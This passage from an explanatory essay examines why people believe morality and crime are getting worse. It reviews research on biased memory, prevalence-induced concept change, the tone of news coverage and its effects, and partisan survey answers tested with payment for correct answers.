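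Nearly all of this research is about events in people's own lives, while Mastroianni and Gilbert apply it to what people hear about strangers. That extension is plausible but mostly untested, and there are exceptions. Norbert Schwarz, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, agrees in Axios' *Many people believe morality is declining* (2023) that memories of past threats fade, but says that memories of racism or of horrors such as the Holocaust do not. This fits the polling archive, where racism is one of the few subjects on which most Americans report improvement. People may also remember facts longer than feelings, and explanations that attribute economic gloom to remembered prices depend on this.

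### When a category widens

Biased memory changes how people see the past, but people may also change the standard by which they judge the present. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested this second possibility in seven experiments.

In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. One group saw 50% blue dots throughout, while the other saw 50% for the first 200 trials, after which the share fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The first group's judgements did not change.

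Levari and colleagues then tried to remove the effect:

- They told students that blue dots would become less common. The effect remained.
- They asked students to answer consistently, and offered some of them a chance of a $10 bonus for doing so. By the statistical measure they used, the bonus made the shift about 30% smaller, but did not remove it.
- They cut the share of blue dots suddenly instead of in steps, and found the same shift.
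- They raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%. The category now narrowed, and students called fewer borderline dots blue.

The five experiments with dots involved only 210 students. The other two used less artificial judgements. In one, participants began to call neutral faces threatening as threatening faces became rare. In the other, participants rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals as unethical ones became rare.

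Later work reproduces the effect with dots and finds other limits to it. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues registered their plan in advance and analysed 51 people. The category widened as before when participants got no feedback, but narrowed when they learned after every dot whether they were right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and relax their standard, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and tighten it. Nobody tells us whether we have judged a stranger's rudeness correctly, so the version without feedback is closer to everyday life. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two more successful replications with colours, and finds that models of judgement from 1965 and 1984 predict the size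 of the shift.

Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), review evidence that the effect depends on what is being judged, appearing for women's body size but not men's. They also describe an experiment by Levari in which the effect became smaller or disappeared when the rare category included a wider range of cases as it shrank, so that borderline cases kept their relative position. Similarly, as violence becomes rarer near home, people may still hear of extreme cases from all over the world, which could keep their idea of a serious crime from widening.

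FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* lists the 2018 paper as a candidate for a new replication, ideally in a laboratory. The results on faces and research proposals most need replicating, because the later experiments mainly used colours and shapes.

Levari and colleagues suggest that widening categories may be one reason people believe the world is getting worse, but the experiments support a weaker claim, that widening can keep people from noticing an improvement. Suppose 20 of 100 encounters with strangers are plainly rude and another 20 are borderline. People count the 20 plain cases and 5 of the borderline ones as rude, 25 in all. Later only 10 are plainly rude, but people count 15 of the borderline ones, which again makes 25. They would say that rudeness has not changed, and miss a real improvement. They would say it had increased only if they widened the category by more than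 the problem had shrunk. The effect can therefore help explain why few people notice that crime has fallen, but by itself it does not explain why majorities say things are getting worse.

The experiment in which blue dots became more common shows that people's standards can slip as cases increase. This is another reason to trust the questions about specific acts over the vague ones in the archived polls about the level of morality.

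### The standards of one's youth

People can also perceive a decline when their standards stay fixed while society changes. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that his example of an imagined person born in 1940 applies to everyone, because each generation absorbs the morality of its youth. In his account, society then drifts away from that morality, partly because people stop trying to live by it, so almost everyone correctly sees a decline over their lifetime by the standards they grew up with.

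Alexander argues that people judge by the standards of their birth year, and that this explains study 5b better than biased memory does. If he is right, people should think less of periods before their birth as well as after it, and respondents did rate people slightly lower for 40 years before their birth than for 20 years before. The difference was not significant in either the original study or the replication. But the two estimates are almost identical, and their precision-weighted average is 0.09 points with a standard error of 0.04, so the difference is probably real.

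Respondents to the original study saw an improvement of only 0.08 points over the 40 years before their birth, compared with a decline of 0.86 points since then. If they were seeing drift away from a fixed standard, the two changes should be closer in size, unless people know too little about the earlier period to see how it differed. Alexander's account also does little to explain why respondents thought their own acquaintances had improved, although those acquaintances may share the respondents' generation and standards.

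Fixed standards also explain complaints about church attendance more easily than complaints about kindness and honesty, which people valued in 1940 as they do now. Alexander is more sympathetic to the research when it uses only those specific words, though he leaves open whether their meanings have changed.

### Preferring a year before one was born

In the Ipsos survey on being born in 1975 or 2025, more than a third of Millennials and of Generation Z chose 1975. None of them were alive then, so personal memory cannot directly explain their choice.

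Biased memory could still contribute by making the present look worse than the respondent's own childhood. If respondents then assume that 1975 was about as good as their earliest years, as the flat ratings in study 5b suggest, it will look better than today. In Polytechnique Insights' *Moral decline*, Mastroianni says that people do not single out the 1950s or the 1980s, but seem to think that everything was fine before they arrived. This explanation depends heavily on what respondents assume about the years before their birth, and they must get that assumption from parents, films, school or guesswork. On Experimental History, Mastroianni rejects stories about the past as a complete explanation, because people also see decline in recent years that they lived through. That objection is fair for those years, but a 25-year-old has only stories to go on when rating 1975.

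Widening categories do no better, since a person born in 1996 never judged anyone's behaviour in 1975 by any standard.

Fixed standards can explain the survey results surprisingly well. If people prefer whichever of the two years is closer to their own birth, those born before 2000, the midpoint between 1975 and 2025, should choose 1975, and those born later should choose 2025. In the survey, the older generations chose 1975, and Generation Z, whose birth years fall on both sides of 2000, was almost evenly split.

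The fit is rough, and the survey asked about life as a whole, including healthcare and safety, rather than morality. Biased memory also predicts a weaker preference for the past among the young, because they have had less time to accumulate a perceived decline. A survey that asked people of all ages to rate every decade since 1900 would better separate biased memory from fixed standards. Ratings should fall both before and after a respondent's birth under fixed standards, but only after it under biased memory.

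## Studies of news coverage and its effects

Biased memory can produce an illusion of decline only if people hear many bad things about strangers, and much of what they hear about strangers comes from the news. In Ipsos' 2024 survey, 42% blamed public misperceptions on the media misleading people, nearly as many as blamed social media. The same share said that people have a biased view of the world, for example because they focus on negative things.

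News coverage can explain the perception gap only if it is more negative than events, audiences pay more attention to the negative part, and exposure to it changes what people believe about trends. The evidence for the last condition is much thinner than for the other two.

### How researchers score tone

The simplest way to measure the tone of coverage is to count words from a list of negative ones. Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook did this in *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?* (2020) for more than 20,000 articles and television transcripts, most of them about the pandemic, and found that 4% of the words were negative. Word counts don't distinguish bad news from good news about a bad subject. If the list includes "deaths", "fell", "deadly" and "outbreak", four of the eleven words in "Deaths fell for a third week as the deadly outbreak eased" count as negative, nine times the average share. The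 same problem affects reports of falling crime or poverty, so this method probably makes coverage of improvements look gloomier than it is.

Sacerdote and colleagues also trained a program on 200 articles that human readers had marked as strongly positive or strongly negative. The program identified the two- and three-word phrases that best predicted the readers' ratings, then estimated the probability that each of the other articles was negative. "Clinical trial" predicted a positive rating, and "death toll" and "White House" predicted a negative one.

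The San Francisco index of economic news, which Morris used in his models of consumer sentiment, takes more account of context. According to Rocha (2026), in *Stable Sentiment and Persistent Dynamics in U.S. Economic News over 45 Years*, its designers first sorted sentences into positive, negative and neutral. They scored each word by how much more often it appeared in positive sentences than in negative ones, and reversed the score when a word such as "not" came shortly before it. An article's score is the average of its words' scores. The designers then separated the tone of the day from the habits of each newspaper:

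article score = effect of the day + usual tone of that newspaper and type of article + remainder

The index is the series of day effects, so adding a habitually gloomy newspaper to the sample does not lower it.

Newer studies use language models. Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, had a model label 23 million headlines as positive or negative. On a test set of 1,120 headlines, the model agreed with human raters 75% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 80% of the time. Averaging over a million headlines a year removes the random part of the error, but mislabelling still shrinks any real change. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time on both kinds of headline, and a share p of headlines is really negative. The share it labels negative is

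0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

A true rise from 50% to 60% would appear as a rise from 50% to 55%.

Different tools also measure different levels of negativity. *Monitoring Canada’s Health Care Polycrisis Through News Headline Analysis* compares a word-based tool with a language model on Canadian headlines from 2020 to 2025. The two tools' monthly averages had a correlation of 0.81, but the language model gave the lower score in 57 of 58 months. A statement such as "91% of stories are negative" therefore depends heavily on the tool. Trends are more reliable, provided that the tool's errors stay the same from year to year.

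### Coverage of the pandemic

The phrase-based program's 91% figure is for stories from major American outlets between January and July 2020. Its figure was 54% for major English-language outlets in other countries and 65% for scientific journals. After adjusting for article length and week of publication, Sacerdote and colleagues estimated the gap between American and foreign major outlets at 25 percentage points.

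Some of this gap may come from the program. "White House" appears far more often in American coverage, so a program that treats the phrase as a sign of bad news will rate American stories as more negative because they cover American politics. By the word count, which has no such bias, the American outlets were still more negative, but only by 0.23 standard deviations. The pandemic also differed between countries, and Australia, one of the comparison countries, had a much milder outbreak than the United States in those months.

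The share of negative stories in American coverage did not follow the number of new American cases. Major outlets ran about 15,000 stories that mentioned rising cases and 2,500 that mentioned falling ones, a ratio of 6 to 1. Between 24 April and 27 June, which Sacerdote and colleagues describe as a period of falling cases, the ratio was still 5.3 to 1. They also report that cases began rising again around 15 June, so the period should end about twelve days earlier, and cases can climb in some states while the national total falls. Even so, the ratio barely changed when the national trend reversed, which suggests that outlets chose stories for their bad news.

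Fortune (2020) points out that there was good news about Covid-19 to report, as case counts sometimes fell, researchers found treatments and work on vaccines advanced. Yet vaccine stories in major American outlets were more negative than the average article in the whole sample, while vaccine stories in every other group of media were less negative than that average. Political leaning does not explain this difference, since Fox News stories were about as negative as CNN's.

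Outside the pandemic, the same American outlets were only modestly more negative than the others. The study is good evidence that coverage can fail to reflect a trend, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

### The tone of news over decades

Three long series measure the tone of American news.

| Study | Material | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocha | Economic articles in 24 newspapers | 1980–2025 | Average tone broadly stable |
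| Rozado and colleagues | Headlines on all subjects from 47 outlets | 2000–2019 | Increasingly negative, faster after 2010 |
| van Binsbergen and colleagues | 13,000 local newspapers | 1850–2020 | Non-economic news increasingly negative since 1980 |

The third comes from *(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment*, by van Binsbergen, Bryzgalova and colleagues (2024). They started with a few positive words, such as "boom" and "prosperity", and a few negative ones, such as "layoff" and "bankruptcy", and had a program score other words by how similar their use was. Their chart of the most positive words shows "apprehensive" near "confident". The most negative words include "executrix", a woman who settles a dead person's estate, probably because the word appeared in legal notices about debts. Such errors matter most when the language of newspapers changes, as it did over 170 years.

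The three results are compatible. General news grew gloomier, while economic news rose and fell with the economy and showed no long-run decline in tone that could explain the American sentiment gap. Rocha did find that spells of good or bad coverage now last longer. He measured persistence with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a series with no memory and higher when today's tone tends to continue. Measured over periods of weeks to a few months, the exponent rose by about 0.09 between 2009 and 2025, after falling by 0.07 between 1980 and 1995. Bad spells also tend to outlast good ones. Rocha links the change to the social media era, but the timing is the only evidence for that link.

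Rozado and colleagues report that average headline sentiment changed by −314% between 2000 and 2019. This figure is not very informative, because the average can be positive or negative and a percentage change from a number near zero can be any size. Their counts of emotions are easier to interpret. Headlines expressing anger became 104% more common and those expressing fear 150% more common, while neutral headlines fell by 30%. However, the model that labelled the headlines matched human labels for emotion only 39% of the time, and the human raters matched one another only 36% of the time. Headlines also grew more negative in the 18 outlets that have data for every year, so new and angrier websites cannot be the whole cause.

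A gloomier tone in the news may reflect worse events, so it does not by itself show that coverage became more negative than events warranted. Crime fell for most of the period that Rozado and colleagues cover, but the period also includes the September 11th attacks, two wars and a financial crisis.

### Why slow improvements go unreported

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares how many people died from each of 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with how often the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News mentioned those causes. This comparison doesn't depend on scoring tone. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of these deaths and 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people. The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics.

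This can happen without anyone distorting the news. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the same headline would be true every morning, whereas each murder is a new event with its own victim and story. Steady improvement is not news for the same reason. By the World Bank figures used earlier, the number of people in extreme poverty fell by about a billion between 1997 and 2017, or roughly 140,000 a day, and a newspaper could have printed that on any day for 20 years.

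In an invented example, a country has 1,000 murders in the first year and 5% fewer each year after that. Its main newspaper has room for 100 murder stories a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Murders | 1,000 | 599 |
| Murder stories in the newspaper | 100 | 100 |
| Share of murders reported | 10% | 17% |

If news outlets run the same number of murder stories each year, a regular reader will see no improvement after murders fall by 40%, even though every story is accurate. According to Our World in Data, earlier research found that real changes in death rates explain only a tiny part of the changes in coverage, as one would expect if outlets fill a fairly fixed space. But a fixed number of stories would make a falling trend look flat, so it can't by itself explain why majorities say that crime is rising. Some other effect of the news, or of memory, must also contribute.

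### What audiences pay attention to

Editors may choose bad news because audiences want it. Negativity bias is the tendency to attend and respond more to bad information than to good. Most early experiments on it used small samples from English-speaking countries. *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (Soroka, Fournier and Nir, 2019) reports tests of it in 17 countries on six continents.

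*People's responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market* (Warren, 2019) describes a study in which 1,156 participants each watched seven BBC news clips. Five were international stories, some positive (a zoo releasing gorillas into the wild) and some negative (a war crimes investigation). The other two were local, one positive and one negative. Sensors recorded skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and variability in heart rate, which the researchers used as a sign of attention. Both were higher on average during negative clips.

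Individual responses varied widely around the average. Many participants responded equally to negative and positive clips, or less to the negative ones. The bias was not statistically significant in every country, according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, but with about 68 people per country, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Soroka and colleagues conclude that there may be room for more positive news.

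The participants also did not choose what they watched, and a clip can hold someone's attention without being the one they would have picked. A few minutes of arousal does not show what someone later believes. Sacerdote and colleagues found that the New York Times' most-read pandemic articles were 1.5 standard deviations more negative than the average article in their sample, and its most-read articles on other subjects were 0.6 more negative. This is some evidence about choice, but readers can only choose from what editors publish and display prominently.

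### Randomised headline tests

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used data that come closer to a controlled test of what readers choose. The website Upworthy tested several headlines for each story by showing them to different visitors at random. Because the story was the same, differences in clicks must come from the headline or, in some tests, the picture. The researchers registered their hypotheses based on a small part of the archive of these tests before they received the rest. After filtering, they had 12,448 tests from 2013 to 2015, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks.

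Each additional negative word in a headline of average length, about 15 words, raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one negative word added about three clicks for every 10,000 views. The effect of negative words was strongest for stories about government and the economy.

Upworthy randomly assigned visitors to different headlines for the same story, but its editors chose the wording, so headlines with negative words may also differ in other ways. In one test, a headline about a rape at work and a boss's attempt to silence the victim had a click-through rate of 0.92%, compared with 0.21% for an alternative that asked readers to give 12 minutes to support the troops. The first headline is more negative, but it also tells people what the story is about. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for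 length and reading difficulty, but those adjustments don't capture this difference.

Sad words raised clicks, as predicted, but fearful words lowered them and angry words made no detectable difference. These results don't fit the simplest account of negativity bias, that people are alert to threats. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may matter more for what people share, because sharing, unlike clicking, is public.

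Later work extends the pattern to social media. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analysed 43,932 headlines and found that negative wording and wording that refers to social groups have additive effects on news consumption. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* finds that people also share negative articles more. Someone who gets news from other users' posts therefore sees a gloomier selection than the outlets published. About half of American adults get news from social media at least sometimes.

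### When exposure changes and events do not

These studies measure attention, clicks and shares, not whether the news changes beliefs. Simple comparisons of heavy and light news users can't show that either. In a 2024 Pew survey that Our World in Data cites, 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. The news may have worried them, worried people may follow crime news more closely, or both groups' concern may accurately reflect crime where they live. Ipsos' finding that heavy social media users are more likely to doubt elections and believe in conspiracies has the same weakness, and it concerns trust rather than trends.

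A better design uses a change in exposure that viewers did not choose. Italy switched from analogue to digital television region by region between 2008 and 2012. Within days of each switch, the number of free national channels rose from 7 to more than 50. The six main channels' share of viewing fell from 82% to 60% over four years. The economists Mastrorocco and Minale had already shown, in *Information and Crime Perceptions*, that channels under the influence of Silvio Berlusconi, the former prime minister, covered crime more than other channels did. In *News Media and Crime Perceptions* (2018), they used the switch dates to compare people in regions that had already switched with people in regions that had not.

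People who saw less of the crime-heavy channels became less concerned about crime. The government's schedule determined when their exposure fell, so neither a viewer's existing pessimism nor local crime is likely to explain the result. The effect came from people aged 50 and over, who watched more television and used fewer other sources. But the study measured concern, and a person can worry less about crime without changing their mind about whether it has risen.

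Peru had a gap like the American one, with perceived crime rising while surveys of victims showed a fall. Velásquez, Medina and colleagues (2020), in *I Read the News Today, oh Boy*, measured how many square centimetres newspapers gave to crime in each province and looked for short-term departures from the province's own trend. A spike in negative crime news raised perceptions of crime. Comparing each province with itself rules out lasting differences between provinces as the explanation, but the spikes may have reflected real crimes. A temporary effect would also have to keep recurring to explain a gap that lasts for years.

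Media attention may also affect what people do. In *Media portrayal and location behavior*, Sobhani, Burger and colleagues compared coverage of crime in American cities with reported crime, and found that differences in media attention help explain changes in house prices. Buyers may be reacting to the coverage, or to disorder that reporters notice but police don't record.

Experiments can control exposure completely, but they are less realistic. In *Explaining Misperceptions of Crime*, the political scientists Esberg and Mummolo (2018) gave accurate crime statistics to Americans, who readily corrected their beliefs. The correction was weaker when the same statistics appeared in a typical crime news article. Esberg and Mummolo conclude that people misjudge crime because of how often, and in what form, they see the figures. The experiment shows that people can learn the trend, but because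 participants had just read the statistics, it doesn't show that they would remember the trend in a Gallup poll a year later.

News may affect beliefs about other people's morals in a similar way. *Buffering the effects of bad news* cites research in which news of immoral acts lowered people's belief in the goodness of others, and reports that seeing stories of kindness afterwards reduces the ill effects of such news. Again, the exposure was brief, and people can think less of others without believing that others used to be better.

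### The weakest link

The media explanation is weakest in its claim that exposure to news shapes beliefs about trends. The Italian and Peruvian studies make it likely that crime coverage affects how people feel about crime, and the American experiment shows that figures can change beliefs about the trend. These studies do not show how much of the gap between the polls and the statistics would disappear if the news people saw were representative. A more direct test would be to pay a random half of a large sample to change their news sources for several months, then ask everyone whether crime had risen over a stated period.

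Three extra clicks per 10,000 views will hardly change anyone's beliefs, but an editor who always publishes the winning headline will produce a gloomier website over time. The headline tests can't measure how much gloomier this makes readers.

Trends over time count against the idea that the tone of the news is the main influence on public pessimism. Non-economic news in local papers has grown more negative since 1980, yet the share of Americans reporting moral decline showed no clear trend up to 2019, and the share who said national crime was up fell steeply during the 1990s.

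A weaker version of the news explanation is still possible. News was mostly about bad events in 1949 too, and a steady supply of bad news could produce a steady level of pessimism, which biased memory would turn into a belief in decline. On this account, the increasingly negative coverage of recent decades adds little. Social media can't be the main cause, because the belief was already common 60 years before social media existed. People also complained about morals before there were newspapers, as Livy did, so the news is at most one way people hear about strangers behaving badly.

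### The case for reporting failures

Journalists can reply that the public needs to hear about dangers and failures more than about things that work, and that exposing a failure is often the first step to fixing it. Coverage of the pandemic gives this argument some support. The benefits of wearing masks appeared in 5% of the major American outlets' stories, compared with 0.6% of foreign outlets' stories, and the benefits of social distancing in 4% compared with 1%. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Perspectives on U.S. Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), it is unclear whether American outlets over-reported bad news. If gloomy coverage persuaded people to take precautions, it may have helped cause the fall in cases that the outlets neglected.

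That gives a watchdog a reason to be negative, but not to become steadily more negative. Van Binsbergen and colleagues make this point in a passage reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, and suggest that growing competition for readers explains the trend better. Cautious reporting can also be wrong. Major American outlets began to cover the Oxford vaccine team in late April 2020, two months after a local British paper. CNN's first story opened by quoting England's chief medical officer, who called the chance of a vaccine or treatment within the next calendar year "incredibly small". Britain was vaccinating people by December. The reporters were right to quote a well-qualified expert, but readers still came away too pessimistic.

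Whether the absence of good news misleads readers partly depends on how they use the news. Someone who reads it as a list of problems that need attention will not be misled. But more than 80% of people in the surveys that Our World in Data cites follow the news to know what is going on in the world, which suggests that many treat it as a fair sample of events. Reporters could add the long-run figure to each crime story, but in Esberg and Mummolo's experiment, statistics persuaded people least when they appeared in crime stories.

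## Party loyalty and payment for correct answers

The tone of the news changes slowly, but Americans' ratings of their country can change within a year of an election, usually in opposite directions for supporters of the two main parties. In October 2024, when Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president, 90% of Republicans told Gallup that national crime had risen over the past year. A year later, under Donald Trump, a Republican, just over half said so. The share of Democrats who said so rose, but by less than the Republican share fell. The table combines figures from Gallup's *Smaller Majorities Say Crime In U.S. Is Serious, Increasing* and The Washington Times (2025).

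| October | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 90% | 78% | 58% | 77% |
| 2024 | 90% | 68% | 29% | 64% |
| 2025 | 54% | 49% | 46% | 49% |

Recorded violent crime fell by more than 4% in 2024 and about twice as fast in 2025, so "less" was the better answer in both years. Republicans moved towards the official figures, and some of them may have learned that crime was down. The official figures cannot explain the Democrats' move.

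By November 2026 the Republican share had fallen to 35%, and the Democratic share was 45%. Asher finds that supporters of the president's party were less likely than the other party's supporters to report a rise in 27 of the last 32 years that Gallup surveyed. One exception was 2025, because Republicans had started from such a high level.

Party also affects what people say about crime in their own area. In 2024, 69% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats said crime was up where they lived. The two groups tend to live in different places, so part of that gap could reflect real differences in crime. But in 25 years of Gallup surveys, people reported less fear of walking alone at night when their own party held the presidency, according to The Marshall Project's *Are Americans Worried About Crime?* (2025). Few people move because of an election, so where they live probably doesn't explain that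 change.

The parties' answers can also diverge while the same president is in office. Between 2023 and 2024, under Biden, the share of Democrats reporting a rise halved, and the gap between the parties reached 61 points, the largest since 1989. Gallup suggests that the coming election had sharpened the division. Angelucci, Gutmann and Prat found a similar pattern in news quizzes around the 2020 election, according to Nieman Lab. People asked to pick the true story from a true one and a fake one were 4% more likely to pick it if it favoured their party, and 11% more likely in the days before the election.

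### Consumer sentiment by party

When the Michigan sentiment index reached its record low in May 2026, the average American was about as gloomy as at the previous low in June 2022, but the other party was now the gloomier one. *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship* (Hsu, 2026) gives two sets of figures for 2022 because Michigan was then interviewing by telephone while testing a web version.

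| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (Biden), telephone | 66.4 | 48.5 | 33.0 | 50.0 |
| June 2022 (Biden), web | 62.8 | 40.7 | 31.3 | 46.3 |
| May 2026 (Trump), web | 32.8 | 40.6 | 84.6 | 44.8 |

In the web figures, Republicans' score rose by 53 points and Democrats' fell by 30, while independents' did not change. The party out of power scored in the low 30s both times. Hsu reports that the president's party has scored highest, with independents in between, since at least the Reagan administration.

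However, the difference has grown from less than 20 points in the spring of 2008 to 55 points in the spring of 2026, according to Claudia Sahm, an economist who used to forecast consumer spending at the Federal Reserve. *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It* (Sahm 2026) finds a difference of only 13 points between the richest and the poorest third of households. Income affects how well a family lives far more directly than its party does, so the respondents' own circumstances can hardly explain most of the 55-point difference.

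Some of the partisan gap in economic ratings may come from people changing their party label. Respondents to the Michigan survey are interviewed again after six and twelve months, and about one in five names a different affiliation than in the previous interview. A Republican who is unhappy with the economy may start to answer "independent". That raises the average rating among the remaining Republicans even if nobody's view of the economy has changed.

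### Belief, loyalty or a guess

Older surveys also show Democrats and Republicans disagreeing about facts. In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's second term, the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it was better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. In 1996, after the budget deficit had fallen steeply under Bill Clinton, 39% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said it had decreased. Both examples appear in *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015).

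A strong Democrat who said in 1988 that unemployment had not improved may have believed it, perhaps because the news they followed focused on job losses. They may also have known better but not wanted to give Reagan credit. This is called expressive responding, which means answering a factual question to support one's side rather than to report one's belief. Or they may have had no idea, and reasoned that things were probably bad under a president they disliked.

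Only the first of these is a settled false belief, but an interviewer who hears "more" cannot tell which kind of answer it is. A researcher who treats them all as beliefs will overstate how wrong the public is. John Roman, a crime researcher at NORC, told the Marshall Project that a growing number of people in both parties answer questions about crime in a way that signals support for their side, even when that contradicts their own experience.

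### Paying for correct answers

Several political scientists have tried to separate party loyalty from sincere belief by paying respondents for correct answers. In a hypothetical example, a respondent gets satisfaction worth 10 cents from giving the answer that flatters their party, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the unflattering answer is correct. An ordinary survey pays nothing for accuracy, so they give the flattering answer. If a correct answer pays $1, the flattering answer is worth 10 + 30 = 40 cents on average and the unflattering one 70 cents, so they switch.

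Paying for correct answers does not remove the effect of party loyalty when a respondent thinks the two answers are equally likely. The answer that flatters their party is worth 60 cents to them and the other 50, so they still choose the flattering one. If "I don't know" paid 65 cents, they would choose that instead.

Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber tested payment for correct answers and for "don't know" answers in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). Their first experiment was part of a large election survey in 2008, and their second, in 2012, used workers from an online marketplace for small tasks. Paying for correct answers cut the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. In the second experiment they also paid people who chose "don't know", and the difference shrank further. So some partisan answers came from people who knew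 they didn't know the correct answer. The researchers left out questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. This may slightly exaggerate the reduction, because some of the differences on the questions they kept will have been due to chance.

Prior, Sood and Khanna ran experiments on two national samples, 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, while George W. Bush was president. Each person estimated five facts, such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. They had no "don't know" option, and a time limit made it hard to look up answers. Randomly chosen participants earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008.

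They measured bias as the share of answers that erred in favor of the respondent's party minus the share that erred against it. A Republican who made the economy look better than it was under Bush erred in favor of their party, as did a Democrat who made it look worse. Among unpaid partisans, 39.6% of answers erred in favor of their party and 28.1% erred against it, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment cut the bias almost in half, to 6.1 points. The margin of error for this reduction runs from almost none of the bias to nearly all of it, though the similar result from Bullock and colleagues makes the extremes less likely.

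Without payment, partisans who knew more about politics in general were more biased than those who knew little. Payment for correct answers made the better-informed partisans less biased, and this difference disappeared. It had no effect on those who knew little, presumably because they had no better answer to give.

### Learning what the researcher counts as correct

In 2008 another third of the sample received no money but read an appeal to answer as accurately as they could. The table shows the results for partisans whose questions did not mention Bush.

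| Answers in 2008 | No incentive | Appeal | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that flatter the respondent's party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Errors that flatter the other party | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Bias, in points | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The appeal reduced bias as much as the money did, at almost no cost to the pollster. But the share of correct answers stayed the same, and errors that went against the respondent's party replaced some of those that flattered it. Prior and colleagues call this overcorrection. Respondents may have taken the appeal as a hint that the obvious partisan answer was wrong and moved away from it without knowing how far to go. A bias close to zero can therefore mean that people are guessing in a more balanced way, not that they know the facts.

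With any incentive of this kind, a person can win the money only by matching the researcher's answer, which comes from official statistics. The appeal made this clear by stating that the government gathers statistics and that the researchers wanted to know whether these were reaching the public. Someone who has heard the official unemployment rate but thinks the government manipulates it will therefore report the official rate. The researcher will then mistake that person's honest unpaid answer for partisan posturing.

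Distrust of official sources matters particularly for crime. According to Gallup, Americans, and Republicans especially, give poor ratings to the FBI and the Justice Department, which produce the two main crime series. In 2024, a Republican who distrusted both could have sincerely answered that there was "more" crime, but answered "less" if offered a dollar for matching the official figures.

Small payments can also fail to eliminate expressive responding. Someone for whom supporting their party is worth more than $2 will keep giving the partisan answer, so part of the bias that remained after payment may not be belief either. The experiments can overstate or understate how much partisan disagreement is sincere, and they give only a rough estimate of it.

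The questions in these studies were also mostly about levels, such as the current unemployment rate, rather than change over the past year. No participants were paid for correct answers to Gallup's crime question. The closest comparison is Mastroianni and Gilbert's paid question about cooperation, on which people still got the direction of change wrong.

### Evidence that partisans mean it

Partisans' spending suggests that they believe at least some of what they tell pollsters about the economy, since people rarely spend money just to support a party. Prior and colleagues cite two studies by Gerber and Huber (2009 and 2010), which found that after an election the winning party's supporters expect a better economy and plan to spend more, and that consumption rises in areas where many of them live.

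These studies are about expectations, and it can be reasonable to expect more from a government one voted for. Claims about the past year are different, because a new president cannot have changed what already happened. The spending evidence therefore suggests that the forecasts in the Michigan survey are largely sincere, but it is weak evidence of whether Republicans in 2024 really believed that crime had risen.

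Sahm thinks Democrats and Republicans may be drawing on different information. She notes that the Michigan survey asks about party only at the end of the interview, so its questions don't prompt people to answer as partisans. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the unpaid respondents in Prior and colleagues' main comparison showed partisan bias even though their questions never mentioned the president. When the questions did mention Bush, incentives appeared to work only about half as well, though that difference could be due to chance.

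Her other evidence is that independents who lean toward different parties also differ in sentiment, though by less than declared Democrats and Republicans do. Independents have less reason to cheer for a party in their answers, so different sources of information are a plausible cause. Esberg and Mummolo's experiment on crime also suggests that people believe their answers, because participants readily corrected them when they saw the figures.

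### Why a large party difference can leave the average unchanged

Partisan answers, sincere or not, can explain only part of the perception gap. Suppose a country has 100 voters, 50 in party A and 50 in party B, and a pollster asks them whether crime has risen.

| President | Party A: "risen" | Party B: "risen" | All voters | Difference between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From party A | 30% | 70% | 50% | 40 points |
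| From party B | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| From party B, with 20 points of extra gloom in both parties | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |

When the presidency changes hands, the share of gloomy voters rises by 40 points in one party and falls by 40 points in the other. Each party has half the voters, so the national figure stays at 50%. In the last row the national figure is 70%, close to the average in Gallup's crime polls since 2005, but the difference between the parties is the same. Party loyalty explains which voters are gloomy, but something that affects both parties must explain why the country as a whole is gloomy.

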